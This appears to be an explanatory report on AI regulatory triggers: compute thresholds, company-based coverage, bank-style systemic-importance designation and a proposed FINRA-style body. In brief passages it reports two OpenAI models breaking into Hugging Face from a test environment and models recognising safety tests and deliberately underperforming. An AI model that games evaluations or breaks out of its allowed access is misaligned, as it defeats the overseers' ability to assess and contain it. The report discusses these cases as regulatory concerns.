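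The draft classified models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduced a post in which David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that this would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he added that such a threshold would burden smaller developers and give the richest laboratories an advantage. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported his estimate that leading models take about 10^27 operations, 100 times the draft's threshold.

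### Why lawmakers count operations

A developer can work out how much compute it will use from its chips and schedule before training begins. A regulator does not have to interpret a test or predict how people will use the model. A high enough threshold also spares most small firms, because they cannot afford that much compute. Developers cannot easily complain of being singled out, as the four designated financial firms did.

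An alternative to compute thresholds is to test models for dangerous capabilities and regulate the ones that have them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) oppose compute thresholds but think capability tests would be worse as a general trigger. Researchers disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and how to measure them, and some may emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. A developer would also have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities in its own models, since finding them would bring the company under regulation. The EU avoids some of these problems by presuming capability above a compute threshold, though its tests still matter for models below it.

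But a fixed compute threshold can miss dangerous models and cover harmless ones. Compute is an input, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. Matching a model that took 10^26 operations in 2025 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2027, just over the EU's threshold, and 3.7 × 10^24 in 2028, well below it. Cheaper chips also let more companies cross the threshold with models that are no longer near the frontier.

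Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released its first models of this kind in September 2024, the same month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Even the small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though it was almost certainly below the bill's threshold. Reasoning models do better the longer they think, but the training total excludes that computing because it happens after training. The total also doesn't measure what a hundred small models can do together.

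Even within training, people can reasonably disagree about which computing to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask about failed runs that restart from an earlier point, computing used to generate artificial training data, and models that keep learning after release. Lawmakers have answered some of these questions, but not always in the same way. The AI Act's recitals include artificial data in the total, while SB 53 names fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) but does not mention artificial data. The same model could therefore have a higher compute total under the AI Act than under SB 53, and a developer close to a threshold would have reason to prefer the smaller count.

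### Frontier models below the line

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. This is the clearest evidence yet that frontier models can fall below California's threshold, which is also 10^26 operations. The training totals include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that cites a clarification by Sam McCandlish of Anthropic. A reply to the post points out that the largest Claude models could still exceed 10^26.

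That exception matters under SB 53 because one model above the 10^26 threshold is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, and its revenue then makes it a large one. But developers must publish a report on release only for frontier models, so most of the year's Claude models would not legally need one. If a developer kept all its models below the threshold, the law would not cover it at all, even with $10 billion in revenue, because SB 53 requires both conditions. Covering developers that meet either condition would close that gap, but it would also bring in large companies that do little AI work unless the revenue condition counted only AI revenue or spending.

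This undermines a reassurance that even Ball and Ramakrishnan offered in 2025, when they expected the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed whatever thresholds lawmakers set. It also weakens Sacks's case against a threshold of 10^25 operations. Lawmakers could safely raise the threshold if leading models all took 10^27 operations, but most of the 2026 Claude models took less than a tenth of that. Sacks may still be right that startups will soon reach 10^25, but a revenue condition would deal with that better than a higher compute threshold.

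Another possible measure is pretraining loss, or how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that laboratories base voluntary limits partly on it. Because loss measures results, it reflects gains from more efficient training methods. However, Kaplan warns in response to Pachocki that it does not capture what models gain from reinforcement learning afterwards, when they learn to write code and solve science problems.

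### Regulating the company instead

Dean Ball, who later joined the White House science office, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan would replace the model-based trigger with an entity-based one, which depends on a property of the company. They argue that regulators can approve drugs one at a time because development is slow and a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after release. A bank's products change constantly, and a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight, so much of financial regulation applies to the firm rather than to each product. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, because developers keep changing their models and the safety of a widely used system depends on continuous monitoring.

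Some of the dangers they have in mind do not come from a model itself. A foreign government could steal a company's poorly guarded training method, or an employee could sabotage its safety systems. A company could also quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such things. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the compatible point that how risky AI is depends heavily on its developers' choices, including how they test models and whether they are willing to hold one back.

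Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they would consider counting only spending on compute. Regulators would not need to decide when a modified model becomes a new one, since the company could report at regular intervals on whatever it was training or using. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect a spending threshold to need revision less often than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do. They consider a hybrid a sensible intermediate step, with one model above 10^26 operations bringing the whole company under the rules. SB 53 is partly such a hybrid, since its trigger is a model but its safety frameworks cover the developer's conduct.

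A company might try to avoid coverage by splitting its research budget among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long had ways to treat related companies as one, such as banking law's tests of common control. Such a manoeuvre would also be easy to spot, because by their count there are only five to ten American firms at the frontier. SB 53 already adds affiliates' revenue together. That seems an adequate answer to sham subsidiaries, but disputes can arise even when a company accounts honestly. A company that runs a search engine and an AI laboratory on the same chips has to decide how much of the cost is AI research, and the $1 billion threshold gives it a reason to choose a lower figure.

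Ball and Ramakrishnan have more trouble with dangerous models from companies behind the frontier. If many developers could build a model that helps make biological weapons, rules for the biggest spenders would miss most of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the leading companies would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules. They suggest a separate set of rules for the other developers if there are few of them, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure if there are many. They concede that they have no very good answer. The California Legislature similarly acknowledges in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

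In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) were more sceptical of general thresholds based on company size, and preferred to combine compute with other measures. A size threshold could miss a small company with a very capable model. Under the EU's rules, the Commission could designate that model by name, regardless of its compute or how little its developer had spent, but California would need a new law to do the same.

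## How well would financial-style designation fit AI developers?

The EU, California and New York decide which models or developers to cover, but none of them ranks developers the way the Basel Committee ranks banks, by how much damage their failure would do. A few researchers have proposed a system closer to the one used for banks.

### A "systemically important" tier for AI

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal. It deals with the AI systems that developers use internally, which are often more capable than anything they have released and which most rules do not cover. Mehta would designate a laboratory as a "Systemically Important AI Institution" if its failure or compromise would have serious consequences across the AI ecosystem. A laboratory could qualify because of its capability footprint, its concentration of compute, or its downstream integration,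 meaning how far other systems depend on its models. Unlike the Basel Committee, Mehta does not give indicators, weights or a cut-off for these criteria.

A bank's surcharge is a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. In place of those assets, Mehta uses an estimate of how much harm a misbehaving model could do:

estimate = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. In Mehta's example, an internal research agent took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and has an autonomy of 0.70 and a reach of 0.15, so the estimate is about 3.2 × 10^25. Because the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can access, the regulator uses the top of the plausible range for both factors, 0.85 and 0.25. The estimate doubles to 6.4 × 10^25, which is above the strictest tier's threshold of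 5 × 10^25.

The tier also requires 1,000 hours of adversarial testing. The developer has logged 1,680 hours, but these count as only 588, mainly because its own staff did most of the testing. It must therefore cut off the agent's access to production software until an independent audit, and may not give it more users or tools. All these thresholds are illustrative. Designation would scale such requirements to the laboratory's whole footprint, regardless of any single model's rating, though Mehta does not specify by how much.

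Mehta concedes that the comparison with banks fails in several ways. A bank's assets must equal its liabilities plus its capital, so an auditor can check one figure against another, but AI capability has no such accounting identity. Lenders and investors continually reprice a bank's risk, but no market does this for the risk that a laboratory's model will misbehave. AI capabilities change within weeks or quarters, while credit cycles last years. A central bank can lend freely to stop a panic, but no institution could do anything similar once a dangerous AI system had spread.

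A critic could conclude that ratios and tiers would make AI regulation look rigorous without the conditions that make them work in banking. Mehta replies that he is transferring the function of each bank rule, not its form, and that regulators should test the numbers in pilot exercises before relying on them. Transferring the function works well for some rules but less well for the designation tier. The G-SIB score ranks banks by the damage their failure would do, and a regulator cannot rank AI developers that way without comparable data from all of them.

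*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar idea for a different reason. It argues that societies are resilient when many institutions make different mistakes, and that relying on a few similar models leads them to make the same ones. It suggests obligations that grow with a company's systemic importance, citing the G-SIB buckets as a precedent, and measures to help new competitors enter the market. The suggestion takes up a few sentences of a long paper on what control means, and the paper offers no way to measure systemic importance.

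### Scoring a developer like a bank

A G-SIB score is an average of shares, so a regulator would need a measure for each category and figures from every major developer.

| Category | Possible measure for an AI developer | Do the data exist? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | Computing used to serve customers, or AI revenue | Companies have their own figures, but regulators do not collect them in a common form |
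| Interconnectedness | Base models, training data, cloud providers and software tools shared with other developers | No |
| Substitutability | Share of business use, and how long customers need to switch | Rough estimates of market share; nothing systematic on switching |
| Complexity | How many outside systems a model can act on, and how long a safe shutdown takes | No |
| Cross-border activity | Users or revenue outside the home country | In company records, but not for models that anyone can download |

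Size is the easiest criterion to apply to AI developers. Several laws already use training compute, but it measures what went into a model, not how much people rely on it. The compute a developer uses to serve customers would be closer to a bank's total exposures, but it would miss open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer knowing.

Interconnectedness is much harder to measure among AI developers. Losses spread between banks through contracts, but two AI developers with no contract between them can still share a weakness. Mehta suggests tracking what developers have in common, and treating it as a warning if the same jailbreak (a method of getting past a model's safeguards) works on models from two or more of them. He acknowledges that the necessary measurements do not yet exist, and that banking regulators needed decades of reporting before they could measure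 interconnectedness.

On substitutability, Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that in late 2025 three companies supplied 88 percent of the market for language models that businesses build into their own software. The estimate comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. Market share is also an imperfect guide to how hard a supplier is to replace. A company that uses a model to draft emails can switch in an afternoon, but switching would take longer for one that has spent a year building and testing agents around a particular model.

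Even if the data existed, regulators would have to choose a new cut-off for AI developers, because the AI industry is much more concentrated than banking. A hypothetical developer with 35 percent of every indicator would score 3,500 in each category and overall, while the highest bucket for banks ends at 629. In a sample of 75 banks, the average score is about 133, so a cut-off of 130 picks out banks of roughly average importance or more. In a sample of ten AI developers, the average would be 1,000, so the same cut-off would designate a company with only 13 percent of the average developer's importance. Regulators have no past collapse of a major AI developer to guide them in choosing a new cut-off.

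A smaller developer with 1 percent of the total for every indicator would score 100, which is below even the cut-off for banks. Its score would be the same if its model were the best in the world at helping people make biological weapons. A regulator could use its judgement to add the developer to the list, as bank supervisors can in exceptional cases, but the formula would play no part in that decision.

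The scores would also stay the same if every model became twice as dangerous while market shares did not change. The G-SIB method has this flaw too, but it matters more in an industry where capabilities change fast. Mehta's estimate only partly avoids it, because it measures autonomy and reach relative to the leading systems. He proposes a separate index that would tighten requirements for all designated laboratories when capabilities surge across the industry. Bank regulators have a similar tool, an extra capital buffer that they can raise when credit grows unusually fast.

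### A failed service and a dangerous model

Whether these flaws are serious depends on what the regulator is trying to prevent. If a widely used AI service goes down or its developer goes bankrupt, customers lose something they depend on and may not be able to replace quickly. This resembles the failure of a bank that handles a large share of payments. The damage depends on how many customers the developer has and how easily they can switch, which the bank categories are designed to measure.

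A model can also do great harm while it and its developer are both working normally. Someone may use it to attack a power grid, or it may act against its instructions. The two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in a test environment and serving no customers. A small market share therefore does not make a model safe, though market share matters somewhat because a flaw in a model with a billion users has more chances to cause harm. A regulator worried about misuse or loss of control needs to look at what models can do and how well their developers guard them.

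The EU's definition of systemic risk emphasises dangerous capabilities. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, contrast it with financial scholarship, which concentrates on how the parts of a system interact. Because the AI Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced models, an older model that many banks or police forces rely on may fall outside the definition. A frontier model could also lose its systemic-risk status when newer ones overtake it, even if people go on using it in the same way.

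Hacker and colleagues describe four ways in which systemic risk can arise:

- Many organisations depend on one model.
- Several models fail together, for instance because they learned from similar data.
- A large online platform amplifies a model's output.
- An institution such as a court system or a bank builds a model into its decisions.

Separating the definition of systemic risk from the thresholds that decide who has extra duties would let lawmakers exempt small developers to spare them the cost, without implying that their models are harmless. This would be a clear improvement on the AI Act's wording. But an emphasis on interactions between AI systems helps less when someone uses a single model to make a pathogen, because the harm spreads through the population rather than through links between those systems. A regulator would still need some test of capability.

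### Capital, living wills and supervision

If an AI developer fails, its customers mainly lose a service, so the nearest equivalent of bank capital is a cash reserve that keeps the models running while customers move elsewhere. If serving customers costs a developer $1 billion a month, a six-month reserve would be $6 billion.

Capital requirements would do much less about a dangerous model than they do about bank losses. A reserve could compensate victims and give the owners more to lose, but it would not stop an attack, and a catastrophe could cost far more than any company holds. Mehta replaces capital with testing, audits and limits on what a model can access. These address the danger more directly, but it is harder to decide how much of them to require, because nobody knows how much risk another hundred hours of testing removes, whereas a dollar of capital absorbs a dollar of loss.

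Living wills are useful against both harms, but the two harms need nearly opposite plans. To prepare for bankruptcy, a developer could promise customers a period of notice and arrange for another company to host its models. To prepare for a dangerous model, it needs a plan to shut the model down quickly, as Mehta proposes. The plans can conflict, because shutting a model down does more damage when hospitals and software companies depend on it. Writing both plans would at least reveal those dependencies before an emergency.

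A developer might not follow its plans when the time came, just as the Swiss authorities did not carry out the plan for Credit Suisse. Developers can also drop voluntary plans. Mehta notes that Anthropic's early safety policies included commitments to pause, and that a 2026 rewrite replaced those commitments with safety roadmaps and risk reports.

Of the parts of financial-style designation, closer supervision fits AI developers best. The same supervisors could examine a developer's backup arrangements, security and test results, as well as the models it uses only internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan also rely on supervision more than on any other part of bank regulation in their case for regulating companies. But it is hard to find supervisors with both the expertise and the legal power to check a developer's claims. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),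 part of the Commerce Department, has technical staff but cannot require developers to report incidents.

### Objections to designation

Designation might persuade investors that the government would rescue a developer. If lenders then charged the developer half a percentage point less on $40 billion of debt, it would save $200 million a year, which smaller rivals would not. The idea of a rescue is already being discussed. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming 'too big to fail'*, reported that Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, had raised this question about the AI sector in August. Schmid was talking about the scale and financing of AI investment, not about the safety of models. Large technology companies have committed nearly $2.4 trillion to AI spending, and chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers have invested in one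 another, so trouble at one could spread to others.

Investors can expect a rescue whether or not a firm is officially designated. Banks designated as systemically important also had to issue loss-absorbing debt and prepare resolution plans, and the Financial Stability Board's evaluation found that expectations of rescue fell. A list of important AI developers without such safeguards would signal that governments might rescue them, so the list should not come before the safeguards.

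Regulation can also entrench large companies, because only they can easily afford to comply. This objection applies more to rules that cover every developer than to designation, which doesn't cover small companies. The designated insurers complained instead that their undesignated rivals had an advantage. With AI, though, customers might treat designation as official approval and avoid startups that lack it.

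Banks already shrink their balance sheets at year-end to lower their scores, and AI developers would have more room to do something similar because their figures would depend more on judgement. Mehta borrows his remedies from the Basel Committee, which does not let banks use their own models to reduce their risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of what a standard method gives. For AI, Mehta would have developers publish a standard estimate beside their own and let outsiders audit both. That should discourage flattering inputs, but it would do less about models that recognise a safety test and deliberately underperform. Researchers have shown that some models can do this, and bank examiners face no similar problem with loans.

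The political objection is the hardest to answer. Mehta sees FSOC's policy changes as evidence that even mature designation systems depend on who is in power. He also fears that a government could use AI regulation to spy on developers' capabilities or punish developers that had fallen out of favour. He proposes safeguards including sunset clauses, which would end the system unless the legislature renewed it, and court review of designations.

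Those are sensible protections against abuse, but they also make designation easier to undo. Court challenges and regular reviews helped to empty FSOC's list.

### Critical suppliers to financial firms

Financial regulators can already designate some technology companies because banks and insurers depend on them. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, the three European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets designate critical technology suppliers. They consider how much a supplier's failure would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are, whether those customers use it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. These criteria resemble the G-SIB categories of interconnectedness and substitutability. The authorities can inspect designated suppliers, recommend changes, and impose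 daily penalties on those that refuse to cooperate with an investigation.

The first EU list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Google is a frontier AI developer, so the EU has in a sense designated one, but it did so because financial firms rely on Google's technology services, not because of what its models can do. The authorities update the list annually, and a specialist AI developer could join it if enough banks came to depend on its models for critical work.

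In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The regulators' rules for designated suppliers took effect in January 2025. A year later the Treasury had designated no suppliers, and a parliamentary committee urged it to start with major AI and cloud providers. It is unclear whether the Treasury has since done so.

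These powers are well suited to the risk of a service failing, because whether they apply depends on who relies on the supplier and for what. Governments could extend the approach to companies that supply hospitals or electricity networks. But it would not cover the developer of a dangerous model if no bank, hospital or electricity network used that model.

### A FINRA for AI

The proposal that came closest to adoption in the United States in 2026 borrows instead from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, funded by the securities industry, that writes and enforces rules for brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it. Brokers that deal with the public must generally join, whether or not their failure would threaten anyone else, so membership is closer to a licence than to designation as a SIFI.

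An AI version would cover only frontier developers, so someone would have to decide which companies qualify. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026) proposes including any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 operations. A government supervisor would update that threshold and eventually replace it with a capability test. The supervisor could also designate individual companies that had clearly organized themselves to avoid the rules. Foreign developers would have to comply but would have no vote.

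Thomas would not let the industry body decide its own membership, because existing members could set the threshold low enough to burden new competitors or high enough to exclude some of their own models. The power to designate companies that evade the threshold, as Thomas describes it, might not cover a company that stayed below it simply because it trained its models more efficiently.

A private body is attractive mainly because it could hire people the government cannot. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. The main worry is that industry would control the body. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares evaluators funded by AI companies to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers they rated and lost public trust in 2008. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace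 a Broader…*, Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies but argues that they cannot replace public oversight.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a body to test frontier models up to 30 days before release. Developers would take part voluntarily at first, and later as a condition of selling in the United States. Days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. The administration then circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for companies that make state-of-the-art models, but progress stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

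The White House has since taken a looser approach. At the end of September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026)). On 4 October, President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead an AI task force (Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal…* (2026)). Clayton knows the FINRA model well, having chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020. The task force has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities (AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026)), so its report would be due in early 2027. The plan for a FINRA-style body does not appear to have advanced since then, so the government has still not decided which developers would have to join.
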